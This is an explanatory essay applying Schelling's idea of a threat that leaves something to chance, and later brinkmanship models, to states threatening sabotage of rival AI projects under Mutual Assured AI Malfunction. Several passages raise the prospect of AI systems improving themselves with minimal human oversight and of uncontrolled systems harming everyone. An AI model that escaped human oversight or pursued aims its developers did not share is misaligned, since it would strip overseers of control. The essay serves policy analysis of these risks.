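# The threat that leaves something to chance as a basis for threats against rival AI projects

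## The threat against a rival's AI project and the problem of believing it

The American economist Thomas Schelling proposed the idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" in 1960 to explain how two states with nuclear weapons could put pressure on each other when neither could credibly threaten to start a war that would ruin both. Schelling argued that such a state could still threaten to create a risk of war that neither side fully controls. Since 2025, writers on AI policy have debated a threat by one state to sabotage another's most advanced AI project. Sabotage here means any hostile act meant to delay or disable the project, from tampering with software to firing missiles at the data centres where developers train and run AI systems. This threat faces the same credibility problem because the two countries with the leading projects, the United States and China, both have nuclear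 weapons.

### Why a state would want to stop a rival's project

A government might fear that the rival's project will succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the end point a "decisive strategic advantage", which they define as the ability to get one's way across every form of power indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja think no assurance could calm the fear. They write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

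It is doubtful that any such advantage is possible. Patell and Guest point out that the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation below a disastrous level, which is technically demanding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But a threat of sabotage depends on what governments believe, and they may believe the worst without good evidence. The fact that private companies run the American projects doesn't help much. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

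A government might also fear that the project will go wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, each generation designing the next. Human oversight would then be minimal, and they think even the developer's allies would have reason to be alarmed. OpenAI, which is working toward automated research, acknowledges in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full self-improvement with systems that reliably share their developers' aims.

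A rival's success and its failure can both look like threats to survival, and a worried government need not decide which to expect. The difference still matters for bargaining, because a state that loses control of its AI suffers along with everyone else. It therefore has its own reason to be careful, and a foreign threat only adds to that reason. A state that expects to win dominance has no such reason to stop, so the threat has to supply nearly all of its incentive to do so.

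Figures from late 2026 make recursion a practical matter for defence ministries. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, performs. Claude led about 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own, so this is not yet recursion.

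In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A foreign government trying to judge how close the company is to recursion would therefore have less evidence than METR had, unless its spies obtained more.

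OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The company says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Both companies are American. On these figures, China or Russia has a more pressing reason than the United States to make a threat in late 2026, though much of the English-language writing on the subject describes the United States threatening China. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also quote President Trump's slogan for the contest, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a Chinese planner could reasonably read as a statement of intent.

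### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to build a strategy on these fears is *Superintelligence Strategy*, written in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being annihilated in return.

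The argument starts from the fears above. If sole possession of superintelligence could bring dominance, and an uncontrolled system could harm everyone, then no great power will let a rival approach superintelligence unopposed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and so hot that builders cannot easily bury them. Most laboratories also have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Since states have the motive and the means, the argument concludes, they will threaten sabotage, and a state that expects sabotage will hesitate to make a bid for dominance.

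The means form a ladder, on which each step is more violent and harder to hide than the one before:

1. Espionage, by which intelligence agencies learn what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering that quietly degrades a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model.
3. Open cyberattack on data centres or on the power supply that feeds them.
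4. Physical strikes on the same facilities.
5. Wider hostilities, in which the fighting spreads beyond the AI project altogether.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make this ladder explicit. A threatener would start at the bottom of it, show growing discomfort, and signal which developments would bring a harsher response. They think the rival could then foresee the danger and choose less provocative research.

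The three authors offered MAIM as a description as well as a plan, holding that the AI powers already stand in this position whether or not anyone has announced a doctrine. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version published the same week, predicts more cautiously that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. The cautious wording fits the evidence better. States can very probably disrupt each other's AI projects today, but it is less clear that the prospect deters anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. A defender of the stronger claim could fairly reply that the threat attaches to recursion itself, which nobody has begun, but that means the deterrent has not yet been tested.

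### What kinds of threat there are

The terms in this debate come from the study of war. Deterrence means using a threat to stop an action before it starts. *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides it into two parts. The deterrer communicates a red line, which triggers a response if the other side crosses it, and makes a threat, which is a credible commitment to impose a penalty through that response. For example, Washington would be practising deterrence if it warned Beijing, before China had begun an intelligence recursion, that it would attack Chinese data centres if China began one.

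Compellence uses a threat to make a rival stop or undo something already under way. Suppose a Chinese AI project has begun recursive self-improvement, and Washington demands that Beijing shut it down within a week. Strategists usually consider compellence harder than deterrence, because a deterred state can do nothing and deny that it ever meant to act, while a compelled state has to back down visibly. The two are harder to distinguish in AI projects because development is continuous, and engineers are already working on the next step when a rival warns against taking it.

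Threats also differ in the kind of harm they promise. In a threat of denial, a state warns a rival that it will make the rival's action fail. For example, it might make known that it can corrupt any training run above a certain size, so that money spent on one would be wasted. In a threat of punishment, the state warns that it will respond with harm that outweighs whatever the rival gains. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, proposes using threats of punishment to protect AI projects, whereas MAIM uses threats to restrain them. It urges the United States to commit to responses such as economic sanctions against any state that steals the trained parameters of an American model or attacks American AI infrastructure, and it describes the lack of such a strategy as a significant gap. The same government could thus threaten to sabotage a rival's data centres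 while also threatening to punish sabotage of its own.

All of these threats depend on credibility, which is how strongly the threatened side believes that the threatener would carry out a threat. Patell and Guest note that game theory gives a strict reason to believe a threat, which is that the threatener would still find it rational to act when the time came. A Chinese leader who hears an American threat to bomb a data centre has to consider what the American president would do the day after the recursion begins. By then the threat has failed to deter China, and the president must decide again whether to bomb, knowing that Chinese missiles can reach American cities.

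A threat of sabotage is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of punishment. Once deterrence has failed, carrying out a purely punitive threat leaves the threatener worse off and undoes nothing. Disabling an unfinished project still sets the rival back, so the threatener has a reason to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja use this point to distinguish MAIM from MAD: the saboteur acts before the rival's system is complete instead of retaliating after an attack. Critics dispute whether the prospect of a disabled project is enough to deter anyone.

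### Why a promise to attack is hard to believe

A rival can easily believe a threat of low-level interference. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, and that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. But such interference may delay the rival by only a few weeks, and a government that expects eventual dominance will put up with delays. To halt a determined project, the threatener may have to escalate to physical strikes, and the rival will find that threat much harder to believe.

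Nuclear deterrence works, Wildeford and Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because a state that launches a nuclear attack must expect devastating retaliation. A conventional missile strike on a data centre is a far smaller act, but it would hit the territory of a state capable of the same retaliation, and no one could say beforehand where the exchange would end. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". Training a model kills nobody and looks from outside like ordinary business, so the leader who ordered the strike would seem to have started the war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will shift as officials come to understand the stakes. They may, but the rival has to judge the threat by the norms that exist when it is made.

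A rough calculation shows how steep the problem is. Let *L* be the loss that the threatening state would suffer if its rival achieved dominance, and *p* the probability that the rival would achieve it if left alone. Let *s* be the share of that danger that an attack would remove. Let *W* be the cost of a nuclear war, and *q* the probability that the attack leads to one. Leaving aside all smaller costs, the attack makes sense only if

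*s* × *p* × *L* > *q* × *W*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government considers subjugation as bad as nuclear war, so that *L* equals *W*. It gives the rival's project a one-in-five chance of bringing dominance, and expects an attack to remove only half the danger, since the rival can rebuild. The left side is then a tenth of *W*, and the government should attack only if it puts the chance of nuclear war below 10%. If it thinks subjugation is half as bad as nuclear war, the limit falls to 5%. On these assumptions, an attack that was certain to bring nuclear war would never be worth it. The rival can do the same calculation, so it will discount a flat promise to attack whenever it thinks the government sees a serious chance that attacking would bring nuclear war.

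The weak point in this reasoning is *p*. A government convinced that its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would put *p* close to 1, and might value its own survival as a state above almost anything. Patell and Guest think adversaries could then come to see the risk of nuclear escalation as worth taking. Estimates of how likely this is vary enormously. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of variables for the question. Comparing the literature, Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the estimates and the MAIM paper at the high end. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to run the risk if the rival's leading systems were clearly already improving themselves at an explosive rate. But a threat meant to prevent a recursion has to be believable before one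 begins, and evidence that clear may not arrive by then.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent, writing that the United States was prepared to *risk* nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. The American navy blockaded Cuba, but President Kennedy held back from bombing the missile sites. He accepted some danger of war without choosing to start one. The inequality above allows for this difference, since a state that would never accept a *q* of 1 may well accept a *q* of one in twenty.

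Some of the writing on AI already leaves room for a threat that leaves something to chance. Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping how others perceive risk, a definition that doesn't require the threatened response to be certain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that for deterrence to work, states must see a substantial risk either that sabotage will cripple their project or that pressing on will lead to military escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures for AI governance and rates the danger of war as high in the one where states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. It counts that danger as a drawback, but on Schelling's logic the danger could also give the threat its force, provided that the threatener can raise it without having to choose war.

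## How a risk of war can be threatened when war itself cannot

A threat to resist an invasion is easy to believe. When Winston Churchill said in 1940 that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had first calculated whether fighting would be worthwhile. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, contrasts this with Britain's decision to declare war on Germany over its attack on Poland, a policy choice that could have gone either way. An American threat to bomb a Chinese data centre resembles the decision over Poland, because the United States would not carry it out as a reflex of self-defence.

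In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) explained why a rival may believe a threat to create a risk of war when it would not believe a threat to go to war. This holds as long as the threatener cannot decide alone whether war will follow.

### The climbers on the slope

The best-known illustration is a pair of mountaineers who are roped together at the edge of a crevasse and disagree about what to do next. *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* (Barash, 2020) retells the story from *Arms and Influence*. One climber could threaten to jump unless her partner gives in, but her partner wouldn't believe her, because jumping would kill them both. If she instead walks to the very edge and starts leaping about, a gust of wind or a lost footing could drag them both over, even though she has no more wish to die than before. Her partner can take this danger seriously without believing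 that she is suicidal.

Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm and is so uneven that neither the climber nor anyone watching can tell exactly how great the danger is. He makes it a slope because a climber could stand safely right beside a sharp edge of firm rock, and her only threat would again be to jump. Brinkmanship, in his sense, means deliberately stepping onto the slope while roped to the rival. Between two states with nuclear weapons, the rope is each side's ability to destroy the other, and a step down the slope is any act that makes war more likely without starting it.

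His main real-world example is accidental war. In a crisis both sides put their forces on alert and each worries that the other will strike first, so a false alarm is more likely to start a war than in quiet times. Soviet leaders who understood this had a reason not to provoke a crisis, even if they were sure that no American president would choose nuclear war.

The risk that a crisis will get out of control can deter a state even if nobody has announced a threat. For the AI powers to be already living under an undeclared Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as has been claimed, in Schelling's sense, their leaders would have to expect a bid for superintelligence to cause a crisis that they might lose control of.

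The danger also remains after a rival defies the threat. Schelling compares a state that provokes a crisis and escapes war to someone who survives one turn at Russian roulette and learns very little about whether the game is safe.

### Cutting a threat down to a probability

Unlike a promise, which burdens its maker when it works, a threat burdens its maker when it fails. A government that knew its threat would succeed could threaten nuclear war over fishing rights without risk to itself. But governments never know this, because the rival may care more than anyone guessed, misread the message, or have lost control of its own people. The disaster may also happen by mistake while the rival is preparing to comply. A government that allows for these failures wants the smallest threat that will work.

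Nuclear war is very hard to make smaller, but a government can threaten a lower chance of it. Schelling compares this to someone who wishes for tear gas but has only a grenade, and who could threaten only a chance that the grenade will go off. If a government threatens certain war and its rival goes ahead anyway, the government must either fight or show that it was bluffing. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war and the rival goes ahead, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war.

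A small risk is especially useful for compellence, because the threatener usually has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the rival gives way, and nobody would begin a certain catastrophe. Schelling gives the example of two people in a boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat instead, the other may well pick up the oars.

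The purest version of this threat is a box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner puts it in front of the Russians and tells them that the wheel will spin once a day, with a known chance each time of starting total war. The box will run until they meet his demands, and he cannot switch it off sooner.

The rival needs time to comply, and both sides run the risk until it does. In another of Schelling's examples, a driver with an armed hitchhiker in the car presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has to choose a speed he can bear until the hitchhiker understands. For the same reason, a state that imposes a 1% risk of war each week, which adds up to almost 10% after ten weeks, should demand something its rival can do soon.

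This is awkward for threats against AI projects. Beijing could order a laboratory to halt a training run within hours, but it might need months to prove to Washington that no copy of the work was continuing elsewhere.

### Why the outcome must lie partly outside the threatener's control

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) say in *We haven't got but one more day* that the threatener must give up control over whether the disaster happens while keeping control over how likely it is. They call this a "deliberate and controlled loss of control" and warn that it is hard to do.

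Without the loss of control, the threat is only a bluff. A government can't fix this by saying that it *might* attack and leaving the rival to guess, because, as Schelling points out, saying that one may act also means that one may not. The rival will ask what the government would prefer when the time came, and will conclude, as before, that it would rather not attack. For example, a president who says that all options are open if China begins an intelligence recursion has not ruled out doing nothing.

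If the president instead moved bombers within range and put missile forces on alert, neither government could be sure of getting through the next few days without a clash, even if he still wanted to avoid war and Chinese leaders knew it. Unlike a bluff, which fails once the rival learns the threatener's true intentions, a threat that leaves something to chance can give the rival good reason to be afraid even when it knows those intentions perfectly.

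An automatic response takes away the threatener's choice about whether to act. Cold War strategists often described the American troops in Europe as a "trip wire", meaning that a Soviet attack on them would bring the United States into the war whether it wanted to fight or not. A rival can believe such a threat because nobody can back down from carrying it out. But nobody can call off the response after a mistake either, so if a trip wire guarded against a forbidden AI project, a single mistaken intelligence report about a data centre could start a war.

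Schelling suggested that the troops in Europe were better described as a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of general war rising as the attacker moved from one wire to the next. The roulette box also runs by itself, but it differs from an automatic response because on any given day it will probably do nothing. This is why someone might dare to switch it on.

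Schelling mentions accidents, the acts of third parties and faults in government decision-making as sources of the chance. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) includes accidents and loss of self-control among the sources of risk, though scholars disagree about whether leaders ever really lose control.

### How large a risk can work

The risk has to be large enough to frighten the rival and small enough for the threatener to accept. Schelling derived both limits. The version below uses simpler notation. The probability of war is *q*, and every gain or loss is measured relative to the outcome in which the rival stops.

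Suppose that the rival gains *G* if it goes ahead and no war follows, and loses *L* if war breaks out. (In the calculation in the previous section, *L* stood for something else, the threatener's loss from its rival's dominance.) On average, going ahead brings the rival

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*.

Stopping brings it zero, so it stops if this sum is negative, which happens when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

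The threatener loses *V* if the rival succeeds and *W* if there is a war. Giving way therefore costs it *V*. Running the risk costs it *q* × *W* on average, provided that the rival then retreats. It will accept the risk if *q* × *W* is less than *V*, and the useful risks are those for which

*G* / (*G* + *L*) < *q* < *V* / *W*.

Each limit measures one state's resolve, the greatest risk of war it will accept rather than give way. The threat can work only if the threatener has more resolve than its rival. Each state compares only its own outcomes, so the calculation doesn't require anyone to judge whether a loss of 30 is worse for Washington than for Beijing.

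Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rival would gain 10 from its project and lose 90 in a war, while the threatener would lose 30 if the project succeeded and 100 in a war. A threat of certain war isn't believable, because the threatener would lose 100 to avoid losing 30. But the rival will stop only if the risk of war is above 10%, and the threatener will accept only a risk below 30%, so a threat between those limits can work. At 20%, the rival's expected gain from going ahead is 8 and its expected loss is 18, so it stops. The threatener's expected loss from running that risk is 20, which is still better than losing 30.

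Suppose instead that the rival values its project at 90 and the threatener fears it at 40, with their losses from war unchanged. The rival will stop only if the risk exceeds 50%, but the threatener will accept only risks below 40%, so no risk satisfies both conditions. At 45%, for example, the rival still expects to do better by continuing, and the risk is already higher than the threatener will accept. Better signalling or a braver president would help only if it changed how one of the governments values the outcomes.

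These limits assume that the threatener runs the whole risk even if the rival gives way, as happens when the dangerous period cannot be shortened. If a quick retreat can end the danger early, the threatener runs only part of the risk. Schelling's formula represents that share as *a*, and the upper limit becomes *V* / (*a* × *W*). If *a* is one half, the threatener in the last example will accept risks up to 80%, so the threat becomes possible again for risks between 50% and 80%. An agreed way of showing that a project has stopped would therefore make this kind of threat both more usable and less dangerous to carry out.

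The threatener must also be able to remove the danger once the rival complies, or the rival gains nothing by complying. *Brinkmanship*, a chapter on the Cuban missile crisis in a game theory textbook, suggests that this could have been a problem in 1962. General Curtis LeMay of the US Air Force still wanted to attack Cuba after the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles.

### A rival whose resolve is unknown

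The threatener doesn't know *G* or *L*. The textbook chapter therefore supposes that Kennedy faced one of two kinds of Soviet leadership and couldn't tell which. "Soft" leaders would rather withdraw the missiles than fight a nuclear war, while "hard-line" leaders would rather fight than accept the humiliation of withdrawing. With the chapter's numbers, soft leaders would withdraw only if the risk of war exceeded 60%, and hard-liners would defy any threat.

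In this model, the danger arises only if the Soviets defy the threat, so the risk Kennedy can accept depends on the probability that they are hard-liners. If that probability is one in three, he can accept a risk of war of up to 75%, and any risk between 60% and 75% will work. If it is one in two, he can accept only 37.5%, which is too low to make even soft leaders back down. The threat becomes useless once the probability of facing hard-liners exceeds about 38%.

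*Brinkmanship* takes its estimate of that chance from Kennedy's remark that the odds of war were "between one out of three and even". This is a loose reading, since he was estimating the odds of war and not describing Soviet preferences. The 60% figure also depends heavily on scoring nuclear war at −8 for the Soviets and withdrawal at −4, which makes war only twice as bad. If war scores −80 instead, a risk of just over 7% is enough. The chapter presents its scores as rough guesses, and the example is best read as showing how a small chance of meeting an immovable opponent can make a sensible threat too dangerous to use.

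Present-day uses of the idea face the same uncertainty. Writing in August 2026 for *War Room*, a publication of the US Army War College, Kristofer Seibt suggests that a threat that leaves something to chance might be what makes deterrence work over Taiwan, but calls the strategy precarious because it relies on the calculations and assumptions of Chinese leaders. A threat against a Chinese AI project would rely on them too, with less history to judge them by.

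### What happens when both sides think the stakes are enormous

High stakes affect the two limits differently. A threatener will accept more risk if it has more to fear from the rival's success, but stopping the rival will take more risk if the rival hopes to gain more from its project. Both may be true in AI, and what the threatener demands then matters a great deal.

In an example where the two states have identical values, each would gain 10 from its own dominance, lose 30 from the other's dominance and lose 90 in a nuclear war, measured from a world in which neither dominates. If the threatener demands that the rival stop while its own project continues to victory, the rival would give up the 10 and also suffer the 30 by stopping, so it will hold out at any risk of war below 40%. The threatener has the same amount to win and lose, so it won't accept a risk above 40%, and no risk it would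 accept is high enough to make the rival stop.

Suppose instead that the threatener offers to stop too, and the rival believes the offer. The rival then gives up only the 10, so it will stop at any risk above 10%. The threatener still fears losing 30, so it will accept risks up to 33%. The offer therefore makes a threat possible even between two states that see the world in the same way.

If each state thinks the other's dominance would be as bad as nuclear war, a one-sided demand would fail because the rival, like the hard-line Soviets in the textbook, would accept any risk short of certain war rather than stop. A demand for a mutual halt could still work. But if each state also values its own dominance at 90, getting even a mutual halt would require creating a risk of nuclear war above 50%.

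A rival may not believe an offer to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise of peaceful use would reassure Russia, so they would presumably expect Russia to doubt a promised halt too, at least if it had no way to verify it.

Beliefs about whether the project will succeed matter as much as the size of the prize. In the first example, the limits were 10% and 30%. If both governments think the project has only a one-in-five chance of working, the limits fall to about 2% and 6%, and a threat is still possible. If only the threatener is doubtful, the threat fails, because the rival will back down only if the risk is above 10% and the threatener will accept no more than about 6%. If only the rival is doubtful, any risk between about 2% and 30% would work. Such a threat is therefore most likely to work when the rival doubts its own project will succeed and the threatener is convinced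 it will.

### Whether the risk itself is believable

Barash objects that a threat that leaves something to chance really does leave it to chance. A state may make its threats more credible this way but leave everyone, including itself, less safe. The worked example supports his objection. A 20% risk was worth running by the threatener's own valuation, but a state that ran a 20% risk of nuclear war in each of five crises would have about a two-in-three chance of ending up in a nuclear war. This is consistent with Schelling's reasoning, since a threat with no real danger would frighten nobody.

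*Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) goes further and calls classical deterrence theory, in which it includes Schelling's work, "flawed, both empirically and logically". The inequality above shows one logical difficulty, since the threatener accepts the risk *provided that the rival retreats*. If the rival carries on, each further day adds to the threatener's risk and may achieve nothing, so the threatener will be tempted to call it off. A rival that foresees this may decide to wait. The problem of credibility therefore returns, though it is smaller because a threat to run a risk for another day is easier to believe than a threat to choose war.

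The roulette box solves the problem by having no off switch, but real governments can usually recall their ships and stand down their bombers. Schelling concedes that a state which can still reverse its risky action has not won just by starting it, and may first have to get through a war of nerves. He still thinks this is better for the threatener than losing by default. The rival can also respond by making the situation even more dangerous.

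## The contest in which each side raises the risk

Once a crisis has begun, each government must repeatedly choose whether to give way, hold its position while the danger continues, or do something that adds to the danger. Suppose Washington demands a halt to a Chinese training run and moves bombers within range of the data centre. Beijing can stop the run, carry on and wait with both air forces on alert, or put its own missile forces on alert. If it puts its missile forces on alert, Washington faces the same three choices at a higher level of risk. The exchange ends when one government gives way or an incident starts a war that neither ordered.

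The American political scientist Robert Powell built mathematical models of this contest in a series of works from the 1980s onward. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, first published in 1987, he modelled a crisis as bargaining between states that move in turn and do not know everything about each other. *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book, describes crises as contests of resolve in which states compete by taking risks until one finds the risk too high and withdraws.

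Two states can keep raising the risk even if neither is reckless. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) describes leaders who hate raising the risk but at each step would rather raise it than back down. He objects to critics who read brinkmanship as a theory of leaders eager to gamble.

### An auction in which the bids are risks

Powell's 2003 model reduces the contest to two states that each decide only when to quit. The longer the crisis lasts, the greater the chance that it has got out of control. Neither state can change how fast this risk grows, so a state can add risk only by staying in the crisis longer.

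A state gains *w* if it prevails, loses *s* if it submits and loses *d* if war breaks out. Running a risk *r* in return for certain victory is worthwhile if

(1 − *r*) × *w* − *r* × *d* ≥ −*s*.

The largest risk that satisfies this condition is the state's resolve:

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

The two limits in the one-step calculation are special cases of this formula. In that calculation, the rival lost nothing by stopping, so its *s* was zero, and the threatener gained nothing beyond the status quo, so its *w* was zero.

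The contest then works like an auction in which each state secretly bids the highest risk it will let the crisis reach before it quits. Suppose the United States bids 8% and China bids 5%. If war hasn't broken out by the time the accumulated risk reaches 5%, China gives way and the United States prevails. Both states have run a risk equal to the lower bid, whereas the loser of an ordinary auction pays nothing.

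In Powell's model, no crisis occurs if both governments know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute one knows that the other will always accept more risk. Since raising the risk could start a war even if it then backs down, it does best not to raise the risk at all. This holds even if it doesn't know exactly how resolute the other is. A crisis requires enough doubt about which side will hold out longer that each can reasonably hope to do so.

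When neither state is sure how resolute the other is, each assigns probabilities to the other's possible levels of resolve. A slightly higher bid improves a state's chance of outlasting its rival but also increases the chance of war, and the best bid is the one at which these two effects balance. Powell solves for an equilibrium, in which neither state could do better by changing its own bidding rule. In this equilibrium, a state bids more if it is more resolute or if its rival *believes* it is resolute, and less if it believes its rival is resolute. As the crisis goes on, each state sees the other persist and learns that its opponent is more resolute than it expected, until one decides that the chance of winning no longer justifies the danger.

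The states bid far below their resolve. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks it equally likely that the other's resolve is above or below 10%. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk if victory were certain, but a higher bid only somewhat improves its chance of winning. A government unsure of its opponent should therefore quit well before it reaches the limits in the one-step calculation, which is a reason to treat those limits with caution.

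Powell also finds that the danger is greatest when the two sides appear evenly matched in resolve. He applies this to missile defence, which raises a state's resolve by reducing the damage it would suffer in a nuclear attack. If that state was clearly the less resolute one before, a moderately good defence makes it unclear which side is more resolute. Both sides then have some reason to press on, and the chance of a nuclear attack rises. It falls below its original level only if the defence is nearly perfect.

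Powell expects that a small nuclear state fighting for the survival of its regime will usually be more resolute than the United States, and that both will know it. In a dispute over superintelligence, it may be unclear which side is more resolute. If each government believes that the other's success would end its independence, each can suppose that it cares more about the outcome. By Powell's reasoning, crises happen when the two sides are uncertain which of them is more resolute.

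The more resolute state doesn't always win, because it may quit first if it wrongly believes its opponent is even more resolute. Powell's (1988) *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, which uses an earlier and more complicated model, calls the usual description of brinkmanship as a contest of resolve misleading. It finds that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. A government that plans to win by caring more is therefore relying on its opponent to judge its resolve correctly.

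### What happens when the threatener uses more force

In the auction model, military strength makes no difference to who wins. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, says this assumption doesn't match some real crises, in which using a larger force improved leaders' chances of getting what they wanted by fighting but also made escalation more likely.

In the revised model, according to the appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), the challenger first chooses how much force to use, which determines its chance of winning a conventional war. The defender then chooses how much nuclear risk accompanies that amount of force. Powell mainly finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. He also finds that a sharper trade-off between force and nuclear risk makes intense fighting less likely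 and low-level fighting more likely. If this carries over to AI, the fear that missile strikes on a data centre would lead to nuclear war should push states toward quieter and more frequent sabotage.

*Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional threats in nuclear crises, suggests that a challenger can manage the trade-off if it has a limited military option that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Such an option lets it threaten its rival with defeat while keeping the risk of war modest. Without one, it has to rely more heavily on the risk of war itself.

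In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (*International Organization*, 2025), the political scientist Peter Schram argues that more force does not always mean more risk. He treats the length of the fighting as the main source of danger. On each extra day, sensors could fail or local commanders could exceed their orders. A long war also gives each side more reason to attack the other's communications, which may make the side under attack fear for its nuclear forces.

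In Schram's model, a defender first decides how large a force to deploy. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender either gives way or fights. If they fight, the war may end at any moment in a conventional victory or in a nuclear exchange. Let *p* be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. The rate at which nuclear exchanges occur is a constant, *n*, and the rate at which the war ends conventionally is *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*)). This second rate is lowest when *p* is one half, because evenly matched armies fight for longest. The chance that the war turns nuclear is then

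*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*))).

In one of Schram's illustrations, where *n* = 0.04 and *α* = 0.1, a war between equal forces has about a 9% chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the figure falls to about 3.5%. A defender that starts weaker can therefore increase the danger by catching up, then reduce it by pulling well ahead.

Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent such a large force into Hungary in 1956. Some 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest, and the Soviet army crushed the uprising in eight days, leaving little time for a confrontation with the West to develop. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to want a quick victory, so the case is consistent with the model but only weak evidence for it.

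A state that threatens a rival's AI project corresponds to Schram's defender, because it wants to preserve the present situation. Its threat works only if the rival fears a war and the threatener would be willing to fight one. When neither state cares much about the dispute, extra nuclear danger tends to undermine the threatener's willingness first, which makes deterrence harder. When both care a great deal, the threatener is already willing to fight, so the extra danger helps deter the rival. A government that wanted to stop an ordinary Chinese AI model might therefore weaken its own threat by making the standoff more dangerous.

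In Schram's model, states can go to war even when each knows exactly what the other wants, because either might win the fighting. Powell's claim that a crisis requires uncertainty about resolve therefore holds for pure contests of nerve but may fail once a state can win by force. Schram's model covers only disputes that are important but don't threaten either state's existence, which may exclude a dispute over superintelligence. The article also does not cover the Cuban missile crisis, because the nuclear danger there arose without a conventional war.

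A bold move reveals different things in a contest of nerves than in one that also involves force. Kenkel and Schram (2024) find that in a "contest of nerves" more resolute states take greater risks and do better. If states can also compete with military means below the nuclear level, a more resolute state may choose less risky or less decisive measures. In that case, the Chinese government couldn't conclude from a cautious American response to its AI project that Washington lacked resolve.

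### The Cuban missile crisis as thirteen rounds

In their conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Dixit and colleagues build a numerical model of the Cuban missile crisis with thirteen rounds, one for each day from 16 to 28 October 1962. Each day, the two sides simultaneously choose whether to concede or defy. If either concedes, the game ends. If both defy, disaster occurs with the probability assigned to that day, and if it doesn't, they go on to the next day.

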